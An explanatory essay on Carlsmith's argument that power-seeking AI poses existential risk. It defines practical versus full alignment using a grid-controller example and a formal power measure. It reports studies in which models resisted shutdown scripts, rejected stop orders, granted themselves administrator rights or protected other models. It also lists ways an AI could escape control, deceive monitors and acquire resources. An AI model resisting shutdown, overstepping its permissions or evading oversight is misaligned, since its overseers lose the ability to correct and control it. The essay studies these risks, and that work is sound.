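# Practical power-seeking alignment and high-impact misaligned behavior in the argument for AI existential risk

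## The argument and the terms it defines

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would qualify, and arguably so would a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens. Some people who write about artificial intelligence worry that it could cause such a catastrophe, and one of their concerns is that it might seek power. Money, computing capacity and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well and has the wrong goals might try to get and keep them against its builders' wishes. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI and call this one the Problem of Power-Seeking.

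Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each. Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The report was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but when he posted the draft, in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he warned that the views in it were rough, unstable and his own rather than the institution's.

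Here is the argument in brief. Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, and the percentage is Carlsmith's 2021 probability for it on that assumption. "APS systems" are the capable, planning, strategically aware systems defined below, and "deploying" a system means moving it out of the laboratory into a position of real-world influence. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
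2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
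6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He never claimed much precision for it, and his low-end and high-end guesses for the same six figures gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

Premises 3 and 4 depend most on definitions, and the list above simplifies their wording. Premise 3 compares two kinds of system by what they would do "on any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed". Premise 4 predicts that some of the systems in use will encounter "inputs where they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways". In both premises, the behavior arises "because of problems with their objectives". The words "inputs", "encounter", "power", "unintended", "high-impact" and "objectives" are all technical terms here or become so later.

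Neither premise mentions human values or requires a system to be bad in every respect. Later restatements tend to obscure this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with simpler claims, including that some capable systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. The review acknowledges that its claims are not identical to his. Carlsmith's premises concern what a system does in the situations it encounters, rather than which goals it has. Behavior in those situations is a narrower matter and in principle easier to get right.

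### The systems, their objectives and their inputs

APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The "system" can consist of many smaller systems working together. He deliberately sets the bar for advanced capability low, well short of "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

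Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A thermostat doesn't plan in this sense, and neither does a language model that only writes out a business plan on request, unless it writes the text to further an objective of its own.

A planner has strategic awareness if the model of the world it plans with is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as an agentic planner, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model represents only the Go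 board.

Carlsmith defines a planner's objectives broadly, as the criteria by which it rates outcomes. The planner uses its model to predict where different actions lead, and picks actions whose outcomes rate highly by those criteria. Nobody needs to have written the criteria down as a formula, and they can be complicated, short-term or different in different circumstances. The system's internal workings only have to be close enough to this description that an observer would predict its behavior well by assuming the description is true.

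An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that means a text prompt. Editing the network's weights, the numbers set by training, does not count as an input. Carlsmith's analogy is a soldier, who can be loyal even if arbitrary brain surgery could make him disloyal. The restriction limits the question to how a given system responds to the world, excluding changes that might turn it into a different system.

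### The grid that drops town B

Carlsmith uses an AI system that runs an electrical grid to illustrate the difference between ordinary and dangerous misalignment. Its designers intend it to supply two towns, A and B, but in certain kinds of storm it sends electricity only to town A. We can suppose that its inputs are line sensors, demand figures, weather data and instructions from the operators.

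On that description alone, the blackout in town B is *unintended behavior*, because the designers wanted something else. Carlsmith leaves "intended" vague and assumes that lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting attempts to shut the system down through the proper channels will generally be unintended.

The blackout may still result from bad information rather than from what the system is trying to do. Suppose the system is trying to serve both towns as well as it can, but a faulty sensor reports that the lines into town B are down, so it stops sending power through them. Carlsmith makes the same point with a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock. That system was trying to do what its designers wanted, but did it badly.

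*Misaligned behavior* is unintended behavior that arises from problems with the system's objectives. Carlsmith describes the grid system's behavior this way. The system might know that town B's lines are sound and still leave the town dark, because in a storm its criteria give weight only to town A. Such behavior is typically competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

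The two cases are not always this easy to tell apart, and Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way of distinguishing them. He credits one awkward case to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Given the trading system's false belief about the stock, its owners would be better off if it were trying to *lose* money, so in a sense it is trying to do something they don't want. Calling it aligned anyway requires a common-sense reading of the combination of objectives and abilities the owners had in mind. A rough test, which Carlsmith doesn't offer, is to correct the false belief and see whether the behavior changes. If town B's lights come back on once the sensor works, the objectives were probably fine. But the test requires engineers to know what the system believes, which is hard to determine with present-day neural networks. If the distinction breaks down altogether, Carlsmith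 is prepared to stop talking about alignment and to speak only of unintended behavior, or catastrophic behavior, whatever its source.

The system running the grid is misaligned and may seriously harm people in town B. Carlsmith thinks it still poses no threat to humanity's future, because it isn't trying to gain or keep power. *Misaligned power-seeking* means active efforts by a system to gain or maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, arising from problems with its objectives. In Carlsmith's account, the grid system would meet this definition if it hacked into other computers to better calculate how to get electricity to town A, or if it resisted people's attempts to remove its control of the grid.

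An ordinary grid controller could do neither, since it models little beyond loads and lines. The six premises would apply to it only if it were upgraded to an APS system, which would understand what operators are and what would happen if they switched it off. Carlsmith expects that such a system, if it planned toward a bad objective, would by default also tend to seek power, a hypothesis known as instrumental convergence. But he treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. He describes two misaligned APS versions of the grid controller that don't seek power. Both plan strategically to favor town A, but one never considers plans that involve seeking power, while the other considers them and rates them very low on its criteria.

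### All possible inputs, or only the actual ones

The grid misbehaves only in particular storms, so whether it counts as aligned depends on which conditions the standard covers. Carlsmith defines two standards. *Full* alignment covers every physics-compatible input, meaning every input that the basic physical conditions of our universe allow. He counts even a bridge in Indiana being struck by a nuclear bomb, a large asteroid and lightning in the same millisecond as physics-compatible. *Practical* alignment covers only the inputs the system will in fact receive. Each standard can apply to misaligned behavior in general or only to misaligned power-seeking, in which case Carlsmith adds the prefix "PS".

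| Inputs covered | No misaligned behavior of any kind | No misaligned power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Every physics-compatible input | Fully aligned | Fully PS-aligned |
| Every input it will in fact receive | Practically aligned | Practically PS-aligned |

A fully aligned system meets all four standards. Practical PS-alignment is the weakest of them, and premises 3 and 4 use it. When Carlsmith restates premise 3 at the end of his report, he replaces the opening version's long phrase about inputs with "practically PS-aligned". A system can be fully PS-aligned and still practically misaligned. The APS grid that favors town A but never thinks of seeking power is an example, since it is practically misaligned every winter if storms arrive every winter.

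Now suppose the grid is the dangerous kind, and one rare type of ice storm leads it to lock out its operators so that they can't restore town B's share. Carlsmith calls inputs like this a system's "bad inputs". If even one such storm will hit while the system is in use, the system is *practically PS-misaligned*. If none ever does, it is practically PS-aligned, though not fully PS-aligned. A copy of the software in a cold country may therefore be practically PS-misaligned while an identical copy in a warm country is practically PS-aligned. Carlsmith accepts this, and notes that practical alignment is relative to a set of inputs.

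The ice storm also illustrates the comparison in premise 3. The developers might test the grid on several years of mild weather and find that it balances loads more cheaply than any human team. It would look like a good product, and they would deploy it in good faith with the fault still in it. Carlsmith calls this sort of system "superficially attractive to deploy". The premise would be true if such systems were much easier to build than systems that never meet a bad input in use, and false if the two were about equally hard, even if both were very hard. Carlsmith's 40% reflects his uncertainty about both this relative difficulty and the absolute difficulty.

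Neither standard requires the grid system to share its designers' values. A system that returned control to its operators whenever it met a storm it wasn't built for could be fully aligned even if its only goals concerned electricity.

Premise 4 adds the last term, *high-impact*. A single system that locks out its operators for a night to keep town A lit has sought power in a misaligned way, but its impact is far too small to make the premise true. Carlsmith suggests a threshold of more than $1 trillion of damage, added up across all such systems. The grid would contribute to that total if controllers in many countries had the same fault and resisted their operators during the same bad winter, or if one system's effort to gain computing power spread far beyond the grid. The power-seeking also has to cause the damage. A blackout would not satisfy the premise, however much damage it did, if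 the system that caused it let people take over as soon as they tried.

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about which of them matters. Carlsmith holds that we ultimately care about practical alignment, so the system to worry about is one that will actually encounter conditions in which it seeks power. He adds that a system that would seize power in *some* possible circumstances is at the least a red flag. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, give this far more weight. Yudkowsky holds that developers should build systems that never search for ways to kill them, and should not be reassured if a system searches and finds none. On that view, a system that would seize power in some circumstances is unsafe even if it never encounters them.

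Another objection is that the definition may be too narrow, because it treats the blackout in town B as a lesser problem even though the residents lose electricity whether or not the software seeks power. Some philosophers also doubt that definitions or mathematics adequately support the step from bad objectives to power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines the formal proofs offered for this step and finds them inadequate.

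## What it means for an AI system to seek power

So far "power" has meant little more than money, computing capacity and freedom from interference. Carlsmith defines it loosely, in a footnote, as whatever tends to help many different agents achieve many different goals in their environment. What counts as power therefore depends on the environment. He gives the example of a hide-and-seek game in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents. The game rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps lying around. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defenses. Carlsmith is cautious about this result, since it is unclear how much planning the agents did and nobody was trying to train them out of the behavior.

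Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as options. An agent with more options is more likely to be able to reach an outcome it prefers. He thinks "options-seeking" might mislead people less than "power-seeking", which they tend to associate with greed and ambition. He observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. A drawback of the milder term is that one agent can gain options without anyone else losing any, whereas the argument's later premises are about people losing control.

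Some kinds of power help with almost any objective. Carlsmith lists five, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. An agent will usually do better at its objectives if it continues to exist, keeps the same objectives, gets better at thinking, has better technology and has more resources. Bostrom calls keeping the same objectives "goal-content integrity". If the grid controller cares only about town A, it has a reason to avoid being retrained to treat both towns equally, because it would then stop favoring town A. Carlsmith adds that an agent may have similar reasons to protect other agents that share its objectives, such as copies of itself.

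He also gives examples of what power-seeking might look like in practice. Sorted by kind, they are:

| Kind of behavior | Carlsmith's examples |
|---|---|
| Escaping human control | Breaking out of a contained environment; making backup copies of itself; resisting retraining or shutdown |
| Deceiving people | Lying about its goals; manipulating attempts to monitor or understand it; impersonating humans |
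| Acquiring resources and abilities | Hacking; getting money or computing power; gaining unauthorized capabilities or information; taking over factories or laboratories; causing people to develop certain technologies |
| Using other AI systems | Building or training new ones; coordinating illicitly with existing ones |
| Gaining influence over people | Getting them to do things for it; making them more reliant on it; manipulating politics; weakening institutions; harming or overpowering people |

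None of these behaviors is misaligned if the designers intended it. A company might want its system to buy more servers, or to hack the company's own network to find weaknesses.

### A formula for power

Carlsmith refers readers who want a more formal definition to Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), who turn the same idea into a number in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent is always in one of a finite number of states and its actions affect which state comes next. A reward function R gives each state a number and represents a goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count: a reward one step away counts for γ times its face value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on. The optimal value V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can expect to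 collect under R. The power of the state is then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E means the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't do anything about that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into something like an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

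Suppose a very simplified grid controller is in a state where, whatever it does, the operators will switch it off at the next step and it will stay off. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The controller collects R(s) now and the reward of the "off" state, x, at every step afterwards, so V*(s) = R(s) + γx + γ²x + … = R(s) + γx/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves x, which averages 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2.

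Suppose the operators leave the controller running, and it can settle permanently into any one of three patterns: favoring town A, favoring town B or serving both. An optimal controller picks the pattern with the highest reward, whatever the reward function. By the same calculation, its power is therefore the average value of the largest of three random numbers. For n such numbers, that average is n/(n + 1), so the controller's power is 3/4.

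Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. In this example, staying on leads to a state with power 3/4 and accepting shutdown leads to one with power 1/2, so staying on seeks more power. They conclude that avoiding shutdown is generally power-seeking, since survival keeps options open. Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal, and the paper's theorems concern when it is. In one small environment, an action that leads to a state with power 3/4 is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

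The formula doesn't include the agent's actual goal, since it averages over many possible ones. While running, a controller whose only goal is to be off has the same power, 3/4, as one whose goal is to run forever. Changing the distribution can also reverse the result. If it puts all its weight on a reward for being off, the "off" state has the most power.

The formula also assumes that the agent knows the best thing to do. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give strange results: some lottery ticket would make its buyer rich, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about, so an agent can gain power just by learning. Their example has five possible end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform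 rewards, an agent that acts at random starts with power 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy end states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

Other people appear in the formula only as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking of this kind disempowers other agents, the outcome Carlsmith's argument is about. The formula also does not depend on intent, so an action that leads to a state with more power counts as seeking power even if the agent got there by accident.

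### Having power, seeking it and keeping it

A system can have great power without seeking any. If a government hands its entire electrical grid to one controller, that controller has enormous influence and may have done nothing to get it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about empowerment, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions affect what it later observes. High empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking, although the measure might help flag agents for closer inspection.

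Carlsmith's definition covers both gaining power and maintaining it. Maintaining it is harder to recognize because the system's power may not change. For example, a grid controller that blocks an operator's attempt to remove it has the same control afterward as before. Calling this power-seeking requires a comparison, and researchers choose different ones. Turner and colleagues compare an action with the alternatives. People who test language models often compare it with what the task requires, and Carlsmith compares it with what the designers intended. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. If the designers want the controller to stockpile spare computing capacity, doing so may increase its power and exceed what the current load requires, but it isn't misaligned.

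A system might also want power for its own sake. Carlsmith mentions that this could happen if having power correlated with good performance during training. He sets such cases aside to focus on power as a means to other ends. His definition of misaligned power-seeking would still cover them, but instrumental convergence wouldn't explain them, since it concerns seeking power because it is useful for other objectives.

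The phrase "active efforts" in the definition suggests that motive matters as well as effect. If the grid controller deletes the program that operators use to shut it down while clearing old files to free up disk space, the effect is the same as sabotage, but the controller wasn't trying to keep control. A controller that locks out its operators because it expects them to cause a blackout is trying to keep control, and its good intentions don't make that harmless.

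Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models. This case is harder to classify. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating a human tendency to protect others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves self-interest, but if a model succeeds, people lose some of their ability to switch AI systems off. Carlsmith's remark about agents protecting others with similar objectives would apply only if the models acted to further those objectives.

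Some power-seeking is misaligned but not very worrying. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, with the example of a robot policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys human instructions. The robot has gained physical control over someone, but an officer can tell it to let go. Whether the robot is misaligned depends on why it pinned the person down. If it mistook the person for a suspect, its objectives may be fine.

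Carlsmith thinks power-seeking is most dangerous when a system uses its advanced capabilities for it. A great hacker who tries to gain power through bad journalism, for example, is less threatening. He chooses not to narrow his definition to exclude such cases, but premise 4 excludes them because it requires high-impact behavior. Premise 3 has no such requirement, so if the robot were an APS system with a flawed objective, pinning down one person could be enough to make it practically PS-misaligned.

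### Measuring power-seeking in language models

What a model writes is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers ask the model questions and have a second model, called a judge, score the answers. The judge in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) scores each answer from 0 to 10 on willingness to acquire, maintain or expand power, regardless of whether the motive sounds altruistic. A high score is some evidence about how a model would behave, but a model can write a high-scoring answer without being inclined to act on it.

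*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a judge to estimate how likely it is that a response shows an unintended intermediate goal that nobody explicitly requested, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. The judge's instructions call this behavior "instrumental convergence", but Carlsmith uses that term only for the hypothesis that explains why such behavior might be common. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, so its method doesn't depend on the model stating a motive.

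*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) puts models in charge of a sandboxed Linux computer and gives them ordinary administrative tasks. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For example, one task is to create a user called "auditor" who can only read log files. A model that also gives itself permanent administrator rights has sought power under this definition.

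Seven models from 2025 and early 2026 completed a total of 2,800 tasks. The judge flagged 51 as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed on 40. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to about 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge probably didn't miss obvious cases, because it flagged every run in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power. But the reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks, and Azarm and colleagues assumed the rest were harmless too.

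Even these low figures include some doubtful cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks, treated the list as permission to start on them, and guessed at what they involved. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination. In some runs, the researchers warned Claude Opus 4.6 that they would terminate it if fewer than 70% of its tests passed. It often went back to repair earlier failures, and wrote openly that it was trying to get above 70%. Azarm and colleagues call this self-preservation, but a conscientious employee would probably do much the same after such a warning.

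The classification matters most when a model refuses an order to stop. Partway through a run, the researchers sent the model an alert with a valid code, telling it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues count these refusals as "resistance to goal modification" and leave them out of the power-seeking figures, even though their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination. Including them would make the results look much less reassuring.

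But there is a case for leaving them out. Claude argued that the alerts were fake because they arrived as user messages instead of system messages, and that someone must have stolen the code. In fact, the researchers had no way to send it system messages mid-conversation. If Claude believed this argument, it was resisting what it took to be an attack. It would then have been mistaken about who was giving the order, which isn't a problem with its objectives under Carlsmith's definitions.

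### Is resisting shutdown an attempt to keep power?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a better-known experiment that directly tests resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models received a message saying that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did so between 88% and 95% of the time.

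Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that models should allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, reports that most models resisted more often when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction into the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's messages.

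Thorstad also describes a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep running the command. The models also complied when told they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which would have given a system that valued its own survival more reason to resist. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, likewise attributes self-preserving behavior in current models to pursuing a goal with tools and awareness of the situation rather than to a survival instinct.

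On Turner and colleagues' definition, avoiding shutdown would generally count as seeking power, whatever the reason for it. Carlsmith's definition requires an active effort to gain or maintain power, and a model that disables a shutdown script only to finish some math problems seems to be making one. The goal of finishing the task explains the behavior but doesn't show that it wasn't power-seeking, because Carlsmith is concerned with power sought as a means to another objective.

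It is less clear that the behavior was misaligned. In the original version, the researchers told the models to solve the problems and didn't tell them to accept shutdown. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that they kept going. Calling this unintended relies on Carlsmith's assumption that resisting a shutdown ordered through the proper channels is generally unintended. There is much less doubt once a user has explicitly asked for compliance, and Grok 4's 72% resistance rate looks like the result of a real effort to keep operating against the user's wishes.

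Grok 4's resistance to shutdown could still be a misunderstanding. If a model complies once someone explains which instruction comes first, it may have been trying to do what the user wanted all along and misread the request. But an instruction can also change what a language model is trying to do. Grok 4 may have understood the milder request and given it less weight than the math problems until a stronger request outweighed them, which would be a problem with its objectives. We can't tell which explanation is right from the compliance rates alone. Nor can we conclude from them that a model has stopped treating shutdown as an obstacle, since an explicit order may just override that consideration.

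Thorstad warns against inferring that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. He argues that the evidence comes from one task in one study, that the task involved no significant harm, that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions could remove it. These are good reasons to be cautious about that inference, but the point about Grok 4 applies only to versions of the task that told models to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in the great majority of runs.

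The sensitivity to wording also matters for Carlsmith's practical standard. Suppose a more capable system resisted shutdown because of a flawed objective, but only when its instructions were vague. Like the grid software in warm and cold countries, it could be practically PS-aligned in one place and not in another, depending on how carefully people there wrote their instructions.

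## The case for judging a system by the inputs it will actually receive

The simplest argument for the practical standard is that harm comes from what systems do, and a system responds only to the inputs it gets. A system that resists shutdown only when its instructions are vague does no harm if nobody gives it vague instructions. If the grid controller would lock out its operators during an ice storm, but no ice storm ever comes, the operators keep control and town B keeps its power. Carlsmith therefore treats practical alignment as the goal and full alignment as a highly reliable way of reaching it, since a fully aligned system behaves well without anyone having to predict or control what it will encounter.

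We already judge people and machines largely by the situations they are likely to face. Carlsmith thinks almost all humans would seek power in some circumstances, especially if it were easy to get and keep, but employers still hire people and restrict their access to money. Engineers don't design ordinary bridges to survive a nuclear attack. Carlsmith contrasts these bridges with a laboratory storing an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. That building should be able to survive such an attack, he argues, because the attack isn't unlikely enough to ignore. He suggests viewing highly capable power-seeking systems in similar terms. The practical standard lets developers disregard events that won't happen, but when the stakes are this high, they would have to be very sure which events those are.

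### What this does to the risk argument

A weaker safety standard makes the case for danger harder to prove. If premise 3 were about full PS-alignment, its defenders could describe strange but possible situations in which a capable system would grab power, and argue that nobody knows how to rule them all out. Carlsmith agrees that full PS-alignment will probably be very difficult, especially if developers keep selecting systems for good performance without understanding them deeply or controlling their objectives directly. But that difficulty doesn't establish the actual premise, since the strange situations may never arise.

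Carlsmith's argument about deployment needs two steps. He first argues that it is plausibly much easier to build systems that look good in testing than to build fully PS-aligned ones. If so, some of the systems people want to deploy would seek power on at least some possible inputs. He then argues that it is hard to predict and control everything these systems will encounter and how they will respond, particularly if the world is changing fast, so some of them will probably receive inputs on which they seek power. A critic could accept the first step and reject the second, for example by arguing that companies will use these systems only in settings they know well.

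### Two sets that must not overlap

Let B be the set of a system's bad inputs, and let R be the set of inputs it will receive. The system is fully PS-aligned if B is empty, and practically PS-aligned if B and R have no members in common (B ∩ R = ∅). Full PS-alignment therefore guarantees practical PS-alignment, since an empty B can't overlap with R. A system that nobody ever switches on is also practically PS-aligned, however bad its objectives, because its R is empty.

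Carlsmith divides the work of keeping B and R apart into two tasks:

1. Designers give the system objectives that don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, X.
2. They and other decision-makers restrict the inputs the system receives to X.

In symbols, the first task is to make X ∩ B = ∅, so that no input in X is bad, and the second is to make R ⊆ X, so that the system receives only inputs in X. If both succeed, the system receives no bad inputs and is therefore practically PS-aligned. It can also be practically PS-aligned if the second task fails, since the inputs it receives from outside X may happen to be harmless.

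The more inputs designers get a system's objectives right for, the less anyone has to restrict its use. Suppose they get a grid controller's objectives right for all weather except ice storms. The operators then have to take over only when the forecast mentions ice. If the designers succeed only for calm days, the operators have to take over whenever the wind picks up, and the controller isn't much use. If the designers succeed for every physics-compatible input, no one has to restrict the controller at all. Conversely, a utility that can guarantee calm-weather conditions on its grid, perhaps because its lines are all underground, can use a controller that works only in calm weather.

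Designers don't know exactly which inputs a system will behave well on, so they have to infer this from the inputs they tried. Carlsmith says that deployment inputs would ideally come from the same distribution as training inputs, but that this seems very difficult, if not impossible, to ensure for strategically aware systems. The world changes, sometimes because of what the system itself does. Deployment also gives a system more influence than it had in the laboratory, and a sophisticated system might notice the difference.

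B can change too. If a system reads something that teaches it to break into bank accounts, a later input that would once have been harmless may become a bad one. Carlsmith counts this as an alignment problem because the system's inputs caused the change, rather than someone editing its weights. Strictly speaking, then, the members of these sets should be whole histories of inputs instead of single messages. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), describes a related problem. As a system becomes more capable, it has more options, so it is harder to keep within circumstances where it is known not to seek power.

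### How rare is rare enough?

Some invented numbers can illustrate how demanding the practical standard is. Suppose a system will receive 100 million inputs, each independent of the others and each with the same small probability p of being bad. The probability that it receives at least one bad input is

1 − (1 − p)^100,000,000

| Chance that any one input is bad | Chance of at least one bad input in 100 million |
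|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

A system that behaves well on 99.99999% of inputs is therefore almost certain to fail the practical standard. Even a system that behaves badly on only one input in a billion has nearly a one-in-ten chance of failing.

Rates this low are also very hard to confirm by testing. Suppose the developers run 100 million tests on inputs just like the ones in deployment and see no misaligned power-seeking. If the true rate were three in 100 million, they would still get a clean result about 5% of the time, and the system would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one input that triggers such behavior in deployment. To rule out any rate above one in ten billion with 95% confidence, they would need about 30 billion clean tests, or 300 times as many inputs as the system will ever receive.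 Engineers can be confident in a bridge without testing it billions of times, partly because they understand the physics. Carlsmith points out that developers lack this kind of understanding of systems they produce with machine learning.

Real inputs aren't independent; one ice storm may reach every controller in a region. Suppose the 100 million inputs come in 100,000 batches of 1,000 identical ones. With p at one in a billion, the chance of any bad input falls from 9.5% to 0.01%, but a bad input would arrive a thousand times. Since premise 4 is about the total damage across systems, one rare failure like this could matter more than several isolated ones. People may also search for bad inputs deliberately and share what they find, making those inputs much more common than they would be by chance.

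The figures in the table include even trivial misaligned grabs for power, so they aren't probabilities of catastrophe. But the calculation shows that the practical standard is stricter than it sounds, because the more people use a system, the rarer an input has to be before its designers can ignore it.

### A property of a system and its future

Practical PS-alignment is an odd property for an AI system to have. Someone who understood the grid controller perfectly could in principle work out B by examining it, but not R, which depends on the weather and on what the utility decides to do. So examining the controller alone couldn't settle whether it is practically PS-aligned. Identical copies in warm and cold countries differ only in R, so examining the copies couldn't settle the question for them either.

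Timing can also determine whether a system is practically PS-aligned. If the utility happens to retire the controller in October, before the November ice storm, the controller was practically PS-aligned all along, but if the utility keeps it for another month, the controller never was. Premise 3 concerns the inputs that systems would encounter *if deployed*, so it can apply to a system still in the laboratory. But a system can usually be deployed in more than one way, and it may be practically PS-aligned under some deployments and not others.

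Many ordinary judgments about safety depend on surroundings. A house that is safe in one town might collapse in another that has earthquakes. Judging a system by the inputs it will actually receive also makes safety depend on surroundings, which seems to let luck decide whether the system is safe. The designers deserve no credit if their controller narrowly misses its ice storm, but the two tasks make the role of luck easier to isolate. Whether the controller behaves well on a given set X is a fact about the controller that its designers can investigate in advance, while they have to forecast whether it will receive only inputs in X.

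When a system is deployed, people can have at most a well-supported probability that it is practically PS-aligned. Carlsmith describes the decision to deploy in terms of what the decision-makers believe about the system's practical PS-alignment. He says the accuracy of these beliefs depends partly on how well they can anticipate and control the system's circumstances, and on how closely those circumstances resemble the tests.

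Carlsmith found it harder to judge the difficulty of practical PS-alignment than that of full PS-alignment. He calls the practical version "a much more flexible and contingent property", because it depends on how a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. A method that is good enough for a narrow system in an undemanding setting might be useless for a system that is very good at strategy and has internet access. He thinks specialization, limits on capabilities and oversight by other AI systems may well help. Even methods that stop working at very high capability levels might help people discover better ones.

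Carlsmith weighs this against how little people understand these systems, the possibility that the systems will work against their testers, and the extreme stakes of failure. Without full PS-alignment, people would be trying to control powerful agents that would seize power given certain opportunities, which he calls "an extremely dangerous game". Shah assigned his own probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got an overall risk of 3%, which he then revised to about 4%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. In the Alignment Newsletter, he attributed the difference mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies and said the difference was tiny compared with the uncertainty.

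### Dangerous inputs

Carlsmith developed the idea further in a 2025 essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*. It is about "dangerous inputs", on which an AI system has a real option to go rogue and succeed. In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, Carlsmith (2025) defined these more specifically as inputs on which the AI has a choice available with "a non-trivial probability of successfully disempowering all of humanity". An input can be safe because the system is too weak to disempower humanity, or because something blocks its options.

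Whether an input is bad depends on what the system would do on receiving it, while whether it is dangerous depends on what the system could do. The ice storm is a bad input for the grid controller, but it isn't dangerous if the operators can walk over and unplug the computer. A system that ran every power station in the world might receive dangerous inputs every day and still do exactly as it was told. The catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind requires a system to receive an input that is both bad and dangerous.

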